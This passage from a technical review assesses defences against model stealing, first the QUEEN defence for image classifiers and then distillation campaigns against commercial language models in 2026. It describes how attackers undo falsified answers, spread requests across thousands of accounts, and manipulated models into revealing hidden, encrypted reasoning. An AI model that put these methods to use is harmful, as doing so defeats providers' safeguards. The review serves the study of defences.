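Many attackers are unskilled or in a hurry, so a defence that stops them is worth having even if experts get through. But even an unskilled attacker can train a good copy despite QUEEN by discarding the probabilities. On CUB200 the resulting copy was within 0.3 points of the best one, and on the other datasets it was within five.

### What recovery costs

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN is "not strong enough to completely defend against such attacks", and that it has limited effect when the recovery network restores the right top label. They reply that the attacker has to train many shadow models and meta-classifiers, which they say takes non-negligible resources, though they don't measure how much.

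*Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which proposes a watermark for proving that someone has copied a model, gives an idea of how much training D-DAE needs. Its version used 20 small shadow models trained on public datasets and a three-layer recovery network. The network learned from a million samples, as many as 20 models would produce if each answered 50,000 images. None of this required querying the victim. If they trained as fast as the shadow models Chen and colleagues used for QUEEN, 20 similar models might take about three minutes. An attacker's models would probably need longer, but the cost would still be modest next to that of 50,000 paid queries and training the copy.

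An attacker who knows which defence is running doesn't need the meta-classifiers. They could also build the recovery network once and reuse it against other models with the same defence, or publish it for others to adapt.

The argument that recovering the original answers takes a lot of work doesn't apply to attackers who train only on labels, since that saves them work. The work of recovery could therefore protect at most the few points of accuracy that separate label-only copies from the best copies.

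### A limit on recovering probabilities

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that no recovery attack can undo QUEEN completely. Their Theorem 3, which they credit partly to Tang and colleagues, covers M images and N classes. Let V stand for all the honest probabilities and W for the ones the attacker receives. For any recovery function R,

E‖R(W) − V‖² ≥ (MN / 2πe) · exp(2h(V|W) / MN).

The left side is the expected squared error of the recovered answers. The conditional entropy h(V|W) on the right measures how widely the honest answers could vary given what the attacker received. The unavoidable error is larger when a falsified answer could have come from more honest answers.

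The proof starts from the fact that the best possible guess is the average of the candidates, as in pBayes, so the error can't be smaller than their variance. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. A high entropy therefore guarantees a minimum variance, and so a minimum error.

A single probability is enough to show what the bound means. Suppose an attacker can tell from a falsified answer that the victim's honest probability for wolf lay somewhere between 0.55 and 0.95, with every value equally likely. The entropy is ln 0.4, and the bound on the squared error is 0.4²/(2πe), or 0.0094. However clever the attacker is, the typical error will be at least 0.097. (The best guess, 0.75, has a typical error of 0.115, so the bound is fairly tight here.)

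Yet the attacker in this example can be certain of the top label, because wolf has more than half the probability across the whole range. The theorem limits how accurately anyone can recover the probabilities, but a defence can make these very uncertain without hiding which is largest, as feature perturbation does. The theorem therefore does not limit a copy's accuracy, and it is compatible with the 81.17% that label training achieved on CIFAR-10.

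The bound also doesn't show that QUEEN is better than other defences. The same inequality holds for every defence that alters probabilities, including rounding, and only the entropy differs. A guarantee for QUEEN would require an estimate of h(V|W) for its answers, which Chen and colleagues don't provide. Read literally, the bound is also zero for confidence vectors. Their entries sum to 1, so the last probability follows from the others, which makes the entropy minus infinity. Leaving one class out of each vector would fix this, but the guarantee would still apply to probabilities, not labels.

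### The threshold test and some doubtful figures

An owner might try to strengthen QUEEN by lowering the threshold T, so that gradient reversal starts earlier. In the threshold test in the previous section, which used D-DAE, the copy's accuracy rose with T, staying between about 74% and 86%. The paper mistakenly claims that a larger T lowers the copy's accuracy, which contradicts its own plot and caption. The same sentence appears in Chen and colleagues' 2024 preprint. An owner who followed it would raise T and weaken the defence.

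D-DAE was not the most effective attack on this model, however. At T = 0.2, D-DAE reached 78.21% while pBayes reached 84.24%, already close to the top of the range that D-DAE covered. How far a lower threshold would hold back pBayes is unknown. (The 65% to 67% that pBayes scored in the test of shadow-model numbers, described earlier, evidently came from synthetic images, since one of those figures matches the synthetic result in the main table.)

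Some of the undefended CIFAR-10 figures also look wrong. With synthetic images, the paper gives 63.51% for direct training but 74.41% for D-DAE, D-DAE+ and pBayes. Without a defence, a recovery attack has nothing to recover, so all four should match, as they do on the other three datasets. The paper gives the same 63.51% for label-only training, which suggests that someone entered it in the wrong row. If it were correct, rounding the answers to one decimal place would have improved the copied model's accuracy by ten points. The result for smoothing without a defence is also odd. With natural images it is 65.43%, about 22 points below direct training, whereas the two were within three points of each other on CIFAR-100, CUB200 and Caltech256.

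These errors don't affect the main finding, which rests on the results for natural images and recovery attacks. But they make it more important for someone else to repeat the experiment, and no independent test of QUEEN appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, print a table of CIFAR-10 results in which the QUEEN figures are probably copied from Chen and colleagues rather than produced by new runs. All 12 match to the second decimal, which would almost never happen in fresh runs because training a network involves randomness. The other columns differ from the QUEEN paper, sometimes widely. For ModelGuard against D-DAE with synthetic images, Wang and Luan give 16.00% and Chen and colleagues give 59.17%. For an undefended model with synthetic images, Wang and Luan give 75.50% for direct training and for all three recovery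 attacks, which supports the view that 63.51% is a mistake. They rate defences that alter outputs, as a group, as partially effective and vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

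## What the defence costs honest users

Attackers who know how QUEEN works can repair many of its falsified answers, but an honest customer probably doesn't know that a defence is running and trusts the answers. QUEEN can harm such a customer by returning wrong top labels, distorting the probabilities, slowing the service, keeping records of past queries, and mistaking the customer for an attacker. In their 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues claimed a "relatively low cost to the model accuracy", and the accepted version keeps the phrase.

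### Wrong top labels

The table restates the accuracy of the four protected classifiers as mistakes per 10,000 images.

| Victim | Accuracy without QUEEN | Accuracy with QUEEN | Mistakes without | Mistakes with | Increase in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.74% | 90.01% | 726 | 999 | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.12% | 74.23% | 2,388 | 2,577 | 8% |
| CUB200 | 82.42% | 80.71% | 1,758 | 1,929 | 10% |
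| Caltech256 | 86.84% | 83.16% | 1,316 | 1,684 | 28% |

QUEEN lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 2.73 points, which would give a customer over a third more wrong answers. Of the seven other defences that Chen and colleagues compared with QUEEN, only adaptive misinformation changed the victim's accuracy, lowering it by between 1.7 and 2.6 points. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes that method's losses to false positives, meaning honest queries that it treats as suspicious. QUEEN reduced accuracy more than adaptive misinformation did on every dataset except CUB200.

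Ullah and Khojasteh propose a minimum standard: a defence should lower the copy's accuracy by more points than the victim's, since otherwise the owner could do as well by deploying a worse model. Compared with no defence, QUEEN meets this standard on all four datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. Compared with returning only top labels, which does not reduce the victim's accuracy, QUEEN clearly meets it only on CIFAR-100 and CUB200. On CIFAR-10, QUEEN lowers the best copy's accuracy by a further 1.0 point and the victim's by 2.7. On Caltech256, the figures are 3.6 and 3.7.

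The number of wrong labels varies between customers. Only gradient reversal changes top labels, and it starts late, so someone who sends a few dozen photographs may see no extra mistakes, while a heavy user sees more than the average in the table. Accuracy also depends on the owner's settings. When Chen and colleagues varied the threshold T on CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy ranged from roughly 84% to 92% and was lowest at the strictest settings.

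### What accuracy leaves out

Chen and colleagues assume that customers want the whole confidence vector, but they measure the effect on honest users only by the accuracy of the top label. Their claim that the defence does these users little harm is therefore hard to accept. If customers need only labels, the owner can return only labels and avoid the loss of accuracy. The greatest harm to customers who need the probabilities may be the damage to those probabilities, which the paper doesn't measure.

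Accuracy can understate the harm to customers, because a defence can change the probabilities a great deal while leaving accuracy almost the same. *MISLEADER* tested three defences that could change each probability vector by an L1 distance of up to 1, enough to turn a certain answer into a tie. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.91% without a defence, 93.98% under random perturbation, 94.58% under MAD and 94.65% under gradient redirection.

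In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues report the criticism that some highly effective defences change confidence scores so much that they harm honest users. Lee and colleagues measured the distortion in 2018 and found an average error below 0.2 per class on most of their datasets. An error close to that limit would be severe in a model with ten classes, where 0.2 per class adds up to an L1 distance of 2, the largest possible.

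More recent work has only partly closed the gap. *MISLEADER* measures its usefulness to honest customers by test accuracy alone. Ullah and Khojasteh describe the cost of ADS-C as exactly zero because they assume customers read only the top label. They separately report the distortion of the probabilities as an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the returned vectors are from the victim model's but not whether a customer can still rely on them.

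A customer who relies on the probabilities needs to know whether they are calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its top probability is 80%. Undefended classifiers are often overconfident, but a customer can often correct much of this with a few hundred labelled examples, by softening every probability vector with the same temperature. No single temperature can correct QUEEN's answers, because QUEEN leaves some vectors unchanged, flattens others and reverses the rest.

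### How many ordinary inputs fall outside the disc

Feature perturbation applies to every input outside its class's disc, starting with a customer's first query. The earlier estimate that this affects 46% of ordinary inputs assumed that a class's points form a round bell curve.

If the curve has standard deviation σ in each direction, the points' average distance from the centre is d = σ√(π/2), and the share of points further away than that is

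exp(−d² / 2σ²) = exp(−π/4) ≈ 0.46.

This is only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues don't report the shape of the clusters or the share of honest queries that fall outside the sensitive region. Other plausible shapes give similar results. The share outside would be 56% if the points filled a larger disc evenly, and 37% if their distances from the centre followed an exponential distribution, with many points near the centre and a few far away. New images may also be more scattered than the training images, because the victim model has learned to group the training images by class.

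Feature perturbation is meant to leave the top two classes almost tied, so the top probability can't be much above 50%, whatever its original value. If 46% of all answers show a confidence of 50% but are right 85% of the time, they alone add 16 percentage points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The 85% is an assumed accuracy for inputs outside the disc, a little below the victim's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10.

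This would spoil the vectors for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the use that Chen and colleagues suggest for them. With QUEEN in place, a detector that relies on the top probability would reject nearly half of the ordinary inputs.

### A clinic with a 90% rule

Suppose an eye clinic sends scans to a classifier and accepts any answer with a top probability of at least 90%. A doctor looks at the rest, which is 150 out of 1,000 scans when the classifier is undefended.

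If the bell-curve estimate were right, about 460 of the 1,000 scans would fall outside their class's disc with QUEEN. Their answers would all come back as near-ties, so the doctor would have to check them. If they included all 150 scans that already needed checking, the doctor would check about 460 in total. If those 150 were spread evenly across the 1,000, the total would be about 540. Either way, the doctor's work would at least triple, but the classifier's measured accuracy would not change, because feature perturbation keeps every top label.

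The clinic can't fix this by lowering its cut-off to 50%. A scan the victim model scored at 99% and one it scored at 55% would both come back at around 50%, so no cut-off could separate them. The clinic might be able to clean the answers with a recovery attack, as a thief would, but it would have to know about the defence and train models to undo it. A clinic that could do that might not need the service.

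Gradient reversal is more dangerous. Suppose that the victim gives a scan probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) for diseased, healthy and unreadable, while QUEEN's shadow models average (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). The formula 2s − v then gives (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). The diseased eye is labelled healthy with 94% confidence, so under the 90% rule no doctor reviews the scan. Such errors may be rare, since the shadow models probably get most typical scans right. Chen and colleagues don't report how often they happen or how confident the wrong answers are.

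If QUEEN's code used the feature perturbation update exactly as printed, with its apparent sign error, the clinic would have the opposite problem. The model would return confidence near 100% for doubtful scans, and the doctor might never see those scans.

### Delay and stored records

On CIFAR-10, the victim model took 1.28 seconds to process 1,000 queries without a defence and 4.28 seconds with QUEEN. ModelGuard, which left the victim's accuracy unchanged, took 2.47 seconds, and MAD took 30.76. QUEEN's extra 3 milliseconds per query would be too short for a person to notice, but a server that spends all its time on such computations could handle only 30% as many queries. Preparing the defence took about three minutes in total. Chen and colleagues report times only for models that work on very small images, so the delay for the larger bird and object classifiers is unknown.

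QUEEN's records for each user take little space because it stores only the position of each recorded query on its map, which is two numbers. With d = 0.1 and the settings from the main tests, it would store about 173 points per class if a user's queries were spread evenly over the disc. For a model with 100 classes, that comes to about 140 kilobytes per user, or 140 gigabytes for a million users.

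Privacy is a bigger concern. QUEEN files each point under the class the victim model predicted, so the records for the clinic's account would show which diagnoses it had received and roughly how many typical scans it had sent. An owner who has promised to keep nothing about customers' queries can't run QUEEN. The owner also can't delete the records every month, because that would reset each user's score and a thief willing to wait could start again with unaltered answers.

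### Customers who look like thieves

An honest customer who passes the threshold for a class gets the same answers as a thief, because QUEEN doesn't distinguish between them. Under the bell-curve assumption with d = 0.1, a customer would send roughly 400 images of a class before reaching the threshold, since only 54% of the images fall inside the disc and QUEEN doesn't record those that land close to an earlier one.

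After that, about 46% of the customer's images of that class would still get near-ties because they lie outside the disc. If the rest were spread evenly inside it, about 23% of the total would fall close to a recorded query and get honest answers, and the remaining 31% would get reversed answers. These shares would never improve, because the score doesn't fall with time.

Some honest customers would reach this point quickly:

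- **A specialist.** A biologist who studies wolves sends 400 wolf photographs in a week. From then on, fewer than a quarter of the answers about wolves are honest, although the biologist has learned nothing about the model's other classes.
- **An archive.** A library wants labels for 100,000 photographs, spread evenly over ten classes. It passes every threshold after about 4,000 of them. Its queries cover every class, which is what Chen and colleagues expect of an attacker.
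- **A company with one account.** Each of 300 employees sends 20 photographs, or two for each of ten classes. No employee comes near a threshold, but the account has sent 600 photographs per class and has passed them all. A new employee's first query may get a reversed answer.

The archive is also an example of how the average loss of accuracy can be misleading. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each class. If QUEEN started that test with empty records, about 4,000 of the 10,000 images would have arrived before the thresholds were reached and about 6,000 after. All 273 extra mistakes would then be among those 6,000 images, lowering accuracy on them by 4.6 points. At that rate, the library would get about 4,400 extra mistakes, instead of the 2,730 calculated from the average. These figures depend on the assumed value of d, but a long job should always lose more accuracy than a short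 one.

The company could avoid the problem by giving every employee a separate account, but a thief would evade the defence the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest countering such thieves by linking accounts by their IP addresses, which would also link the employees' accounts. If the model's owner pooled all users' records instead, 1,000 customers who each sent ten queries a day would take a ten-class model past its thresholds in less than half a day.

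Defences that flag accounts have a similar problem. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, sets each detector's alarm threshold from the most extreme 5% of honest traffic, in batches of 50 queries. If 5% of honest batches raised an alarm independently, a customer who sent 1,000 queries, or 20 batches, would have a 64% chance of raising at least one. Wang and colleagues add noise only to the answers of flagged accounts. They argue that because this is gentler than a ban, the owner can flag accounts more aggressively. But more honest customers would then get worse answers, and since thieves are rare, most of the flagged accounts may be honest.

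A wrongly flagged customer can get much less accurate answers. In one experiment, the noise reduced a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. The noise changed the top label most often on images where the classifier's top two classes were closest. It changed 72.8% of the top labels in the closest fifth of images, compared with 42.6% overall. QUEEN's reversal, by contrast, can change the victim model's most confident answers.

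Wang and colleagues recommend that owners check whether their detectors affect some groups of customers more than others, and that they keep such noise out of safety-critical services. They also point out that customers who use the full vector most need a way to appeal. QUEEN has no appeal process, and a customer who isn't told about the falsification has no reason to ask for one. An owner could give known customers such as the library a higher threshold, but that would require checking each customer's identity, which QUEEN's score can't establish.

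### Puzzles instead of falsified answers

Some defences leave the answers unchanged but increase the computation needed to get them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence in which users must solve a computational puzzle before they can read each answer.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which bitcoin also uses. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending to add to it. A hash function turns the combined text into a scrambled string of bits, which must start with k zeros. The only practical method is guessing. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the user needs 2ᵏ guesses on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

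To set the difficulty, the owner trains a group of models on the victim's training data and has them vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer is assumed to reveal. The server adds up this cost for each user and compares the total with what it would expect from an honest customer who had sent the same number of queries. The required work grows exponentially with the difference. Dziedzic and colleagues measured the total time on CIFAR-10:

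| User | Images sent | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Similar to the training data | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s |
| Knockoff Nets attacker | CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s |
| JBDA attacker | Grown from 150 seeds | 9,000 | 148 s | 200 s |
| MixMatch attacker | Similar to the training data | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s |

The honest customer waited 23% longer, or about 4 milliseconds per query, which is close to the delay QUEEN adds. The two teams used different models and probably different machines, so this is only a rough comparison. The Knockoff Nets attacker needed 161 times as long. But the MixMatch attacker faced about the same added delay as the honest customer and obtained a copy that was 91.7% accurate. This attacker had suitable images and a training method that also learns from unlabelled ones.

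The defence is also less of an obstacle than the factor of 161 makes it seem. The 23,921 seconds amount to 6.6 hours of computing, and an attacker could divide the puzzles among several machines. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that users with faster processors solve puzzles sooner, so a customer with a cheap phone might wait longer than an attacker with rented servers. The puzzles also use extra energy, and the waiting time varies a lot, with a standard deviation about as large as its average.

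The test assumed that honest customers send random images similar to the training data. A customer with unusual photographs could face the same puzzles as the Knockoff Nets attacker and wait 2.7 seconds for each answer. The customer would notice the delay and could complain, and the answers would still be correct. QUEEN answers such a customer quickly but gives no sign that anything is wrong with the answer.

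### Labels only, or fewer queries

Two simpler defences also avoid wrong labels. The table compares their costs with those of QUEEN and the puzzles, using the CIFAR-10 figures.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Probabilities | Added time per 1,000 queries | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2.7 points | Distorted for many queries | 3.0 s | A point for each recorded query |
| Puzzles | None | Unchanged | 3.8 s for typical customers | One number |
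| Top labels only | None | Withheld | None | Nothing |
| Query limit | None | Unchanged | None below the limit | A count of queries |

Returning only top labels is the fastest option, at 1.21 seconds per 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' tests, slightly less than returning full vectors. It would make the clinic's 90% rule impossible, so the doctor would have to check every scan or none. But the clinic would at least know that it had no probabilities, whereas QUEEN returns numbers that look like probabilities and may mean something else. The owner also couldn't add much further protection without harming customers because, as Oliynyk and colleagues note, any change to a label directly lowers the service's accuracy.

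A query limit leaves every answer unchanged, but it slows large honest customers more than thieves. With a limit of 5,000 queries a month, the MixMatch attacker would need two months to collect 8,000 answers, or one month with a second account. The library would need 20 months to label its 100,000 photographs.

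## Extraction of commercial language models and its countermeasures

A language model is also a classifier, and it classifies once for every token it writes. At each step it computes a confidence vector over its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A customer who gets only text sees the chosen tokens but not the probabilities. This is similar to an image service that returns only labels, except that a 500-token answer contains 500 labels.

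To train a copy on an answer with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the attacker minimises

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the copy's probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the copy gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. Each term is the cross-entropy loss used for images, with all the target probability on one token.

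The attacker usually wants to copy only some of the victim's abilities. Anyone can download an open model that already writes fluently, so the attacker needs the victim's answers only for skills that model lacks, such as programming or using software tools. Agreement with the victim's answers also matters less, because two correct answers may have few words in common. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, copies made by two attacks both averaged about 61% on six tests of ability, but one scored 0.337 for similarity to the victim's wording and the other 0.073.

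### What carries over from QUEEN

QUEEN's disc requires a fixed list of classes, each with training examples whose centre and average distance from that centre can be calculated. A request to repair a program does not belong to such a class. An owner could sort prompts by subject, but a subject like programming has no boundary, so CQS could not measure what share of it the queries had covered.

The two settings also require opposite assumptions about attackers. Chen and colleagues expected an attacker's queries to spread over all the model's classes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists huge volumes of requests in a few areas as a sign of extraction.

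Gradient reversal doesn't transfer directly either, since its false answer is a vector and a text service returns one token at a time. A string of reversed tokens would be wrong or unreadable. But the idea of giving answers that are useful to read and bad to train on suits text better than labels. The owner can choose among many correct answers to a question about wolves, while a photograph of a wolf has only one correct label.

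### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, three American developers complained that others were distilling their models without permission. Google described one campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found ways around its access restrictions.

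Anthropic made the most detailed claim, accusing three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and believes the three companies got access through resellers. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

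Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, alleging that it had used thousands of fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

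Some details in that advisory are hard to reconcile. It states that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The American models listed include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but they don't mention any. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download.

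OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. The campaign targeted the hidden reasoning that the models produce before answering. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

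In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined "for security reasons" when he asked for more. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the company also didn't disclose how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

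Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the agencies' charges a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, Shepard reported. China's Commerce Ministry said the American claims lacked a factual or legal basis and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Hong Kong outlet unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026). In July talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

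Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' outputs to build rivals. Chinese companies are not the only ones to have done it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to training his company xAI's models on OpenAI's output.

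### What a provider's logs can show

A provider can see prompts, answers, request times, payment details and network addresses. These can show that separate accounts are working together, and sometimes who is behind them. Anthropic found shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. It also found request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published its conclusions without the records.

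The logs end when an answer leaves the server, so they can't show whether anyone trained a model on it, which model that was, or how much the model improved. Anthropic matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to the company's public product plans, which makes training likely but doesn't measure its effect.

Resellers complicate matters further by mixing extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers. In another case that Anthropic reported in September, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of Claude's answers may have gone straight to those customers, whether or not Moonshot also kept them for training.

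Anthropic and OpenAI also have something to gain from their accusations. They compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic presents its findings as an argument for chip export limits it already supported. These interests are a reason to want the underlying evidence, though they don't make the findings false.

### How much the answers help a rival

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and processed them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A campaign of 13 million exchanges might cover thousands of narrow skills or consist mostly of repeats and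 rejected attempts.

Reuters found that Chinese industry now uses distillation widely, but The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Sources in the Chinese industry credited their progress partly to better algorithms and model designs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't quantify how much the wider Chinese sector depends on distillation.

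Some of the more persuasive evidence that the answers matter comes from Chinese developers. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr quoted a researcher at a large company as saying that getting useful data used to take one attempt but might now take ten, followed by filtering and cleaning. A second source, who works in the data industry, thought the new countermeasures could hurt Chinese developers more than the limits on chips. Both sources had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models. However, neither is named, and the original article appears to have been deleted, according to unwire.hk.

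The first estimate is roughly consistent with one from Anthropic. The company said in October that early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data that unauthorised distillers extract by about 90% to 99%. Ten attempts for each useful answer would be a 90% cut. But both figures measure how much data distillers get, not the quality of the models trained on it.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

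Many recent language models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are valuable for training a copy of the model because they show how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Providers can hide the steps or show customers only a summary. Unlike QUEEN, this defence does not make the final answer less accurate.

OpenAI tested how much protection it gains by showing users summaries instead of a model's exact reasoning. It trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both versions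 could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind when they had less.

Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help less than one might expect, at least against a rival who can train the copy further. OpenAI still concluded that hiding it could limit the transfer of skills for cyberattacks. Because both student models learned from the stronger model, the test measures how much the exact reasoning steps help beyond the summaries, not how much distillation helps overall.

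Providers also have to protect hidden reasoning from extraction. To avoid storing it, a provider may send it to the customer's computer in encrypted form and receive it back with the next request. In the July campaign, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the encryption. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that their attacks no longer worked after the companies responded.

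OpenAI later tested its fixes with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. These attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a new kind of attack might do better.

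An attacker can also ask the model to explain its answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The explanation may differ from the model's hidden reasoning, but it can still be good training material. A provider can't refuse all such requests, because students and programmers make them every day.

### Watching groups of accounts

Defences that score each user separately, as QUEEN does, depend on long query histories. The reported campaigns spread their requests so widely that many accounts would have had almost no history.

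| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot over ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| OpenAI's two busiest days in July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

Providers have responded by looking for links between accounts. A single prompt asking for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not ordinary use. Other signs of extraction include round-the-clock activity, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

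OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Bans alone may achieve little, since Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The providers therefore also share information with one another and with the cloud companies that carry some of the traffic.

The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A provider could give correct information in varying ways, shorten the reasoning, make the style inconsistent, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. As in QUEEN, the provider first judges the user and then decides whether to spoil the answer. An attacker can counter both defences by testing the answers before training on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies already use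 quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed *Antidistillation Sampling*, in which the owner changes how the model draws each token so that the text still reads well but is worse for training another model. The owner doesn't need to suspect an attack to use this defence. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to image classifiers in ADS-C.

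The owner needs a stand-in for the copy, which is a smaller language model with weights θ, and a loss ℓ(θ) that measures how badly the stand-in does on chosen tasks. If q(x) is the stand-in's probability for a possible next token x, a training step of size η on that token changes the loss by about

η · ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log q(x).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. When the dot product is positive, learning the token makes the stand-in worse at the tasks.

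Calculating a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. But the same dot product is also the rate at which log q(x) changes when the weights move along ∇ℓ. The owner can therefore estimate the harm Δ(x) for every token at once by comparing two slightly altered versions of the stand-in, as ADS-C does for classes. The service then draws the next token from

w = softmax(log v / τ + λΔ),

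which is ADS-C's formula with the usual sampling temperature τ added. As before, λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the victim model is partway through a calculation. The next token could be "so" or "thus", which are equally good, or a wrong number. Let Δ be 0 for "so", 2 for "thus" and 4 for the wrong number, with τ = 1.

| λ | "so" | "thus" | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
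| 0.2 | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 47% | 32% |

Δ measures only harm to the stand-in, so the formula doesn't account for harm to the reader. It can't separate a harmless change, such as moving probability from "so" to "thus", from a harmful one, such as moving it to the wrong number. Raising λ should lower the student's accuracy, but it also lowers the accuracy of the answers that customers read.

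Small increases in the error rate also add up over a long answer. If the chance of a serious mistake rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per token, the chance that a 300-token answer contains none falls from 74% to 55%. The defence is most promising where the victim model has several good continuations, and least promising where only one token is correct.

Like MAD and GRAD², the defence depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the attacker's copy, which the attacker may train in a way the owner didn't expect.

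### A benchmark across attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, from October 2026, tests whether such defences still work when the attack changes. It covers six extraction attacks, ten defences, and two ways of rewriting the victim's answers before training a copy on them. In the defence tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, and each copy started from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker sent 1,000 queries and received only text.

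The three most important attacks are SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the victim's answers to a fixed set of prompts, 80% of which come from real conversations with chatbots. SODA uses the same prompts but trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. QEDKS expands three questions into 498 templated queries and 499 follow-ups.

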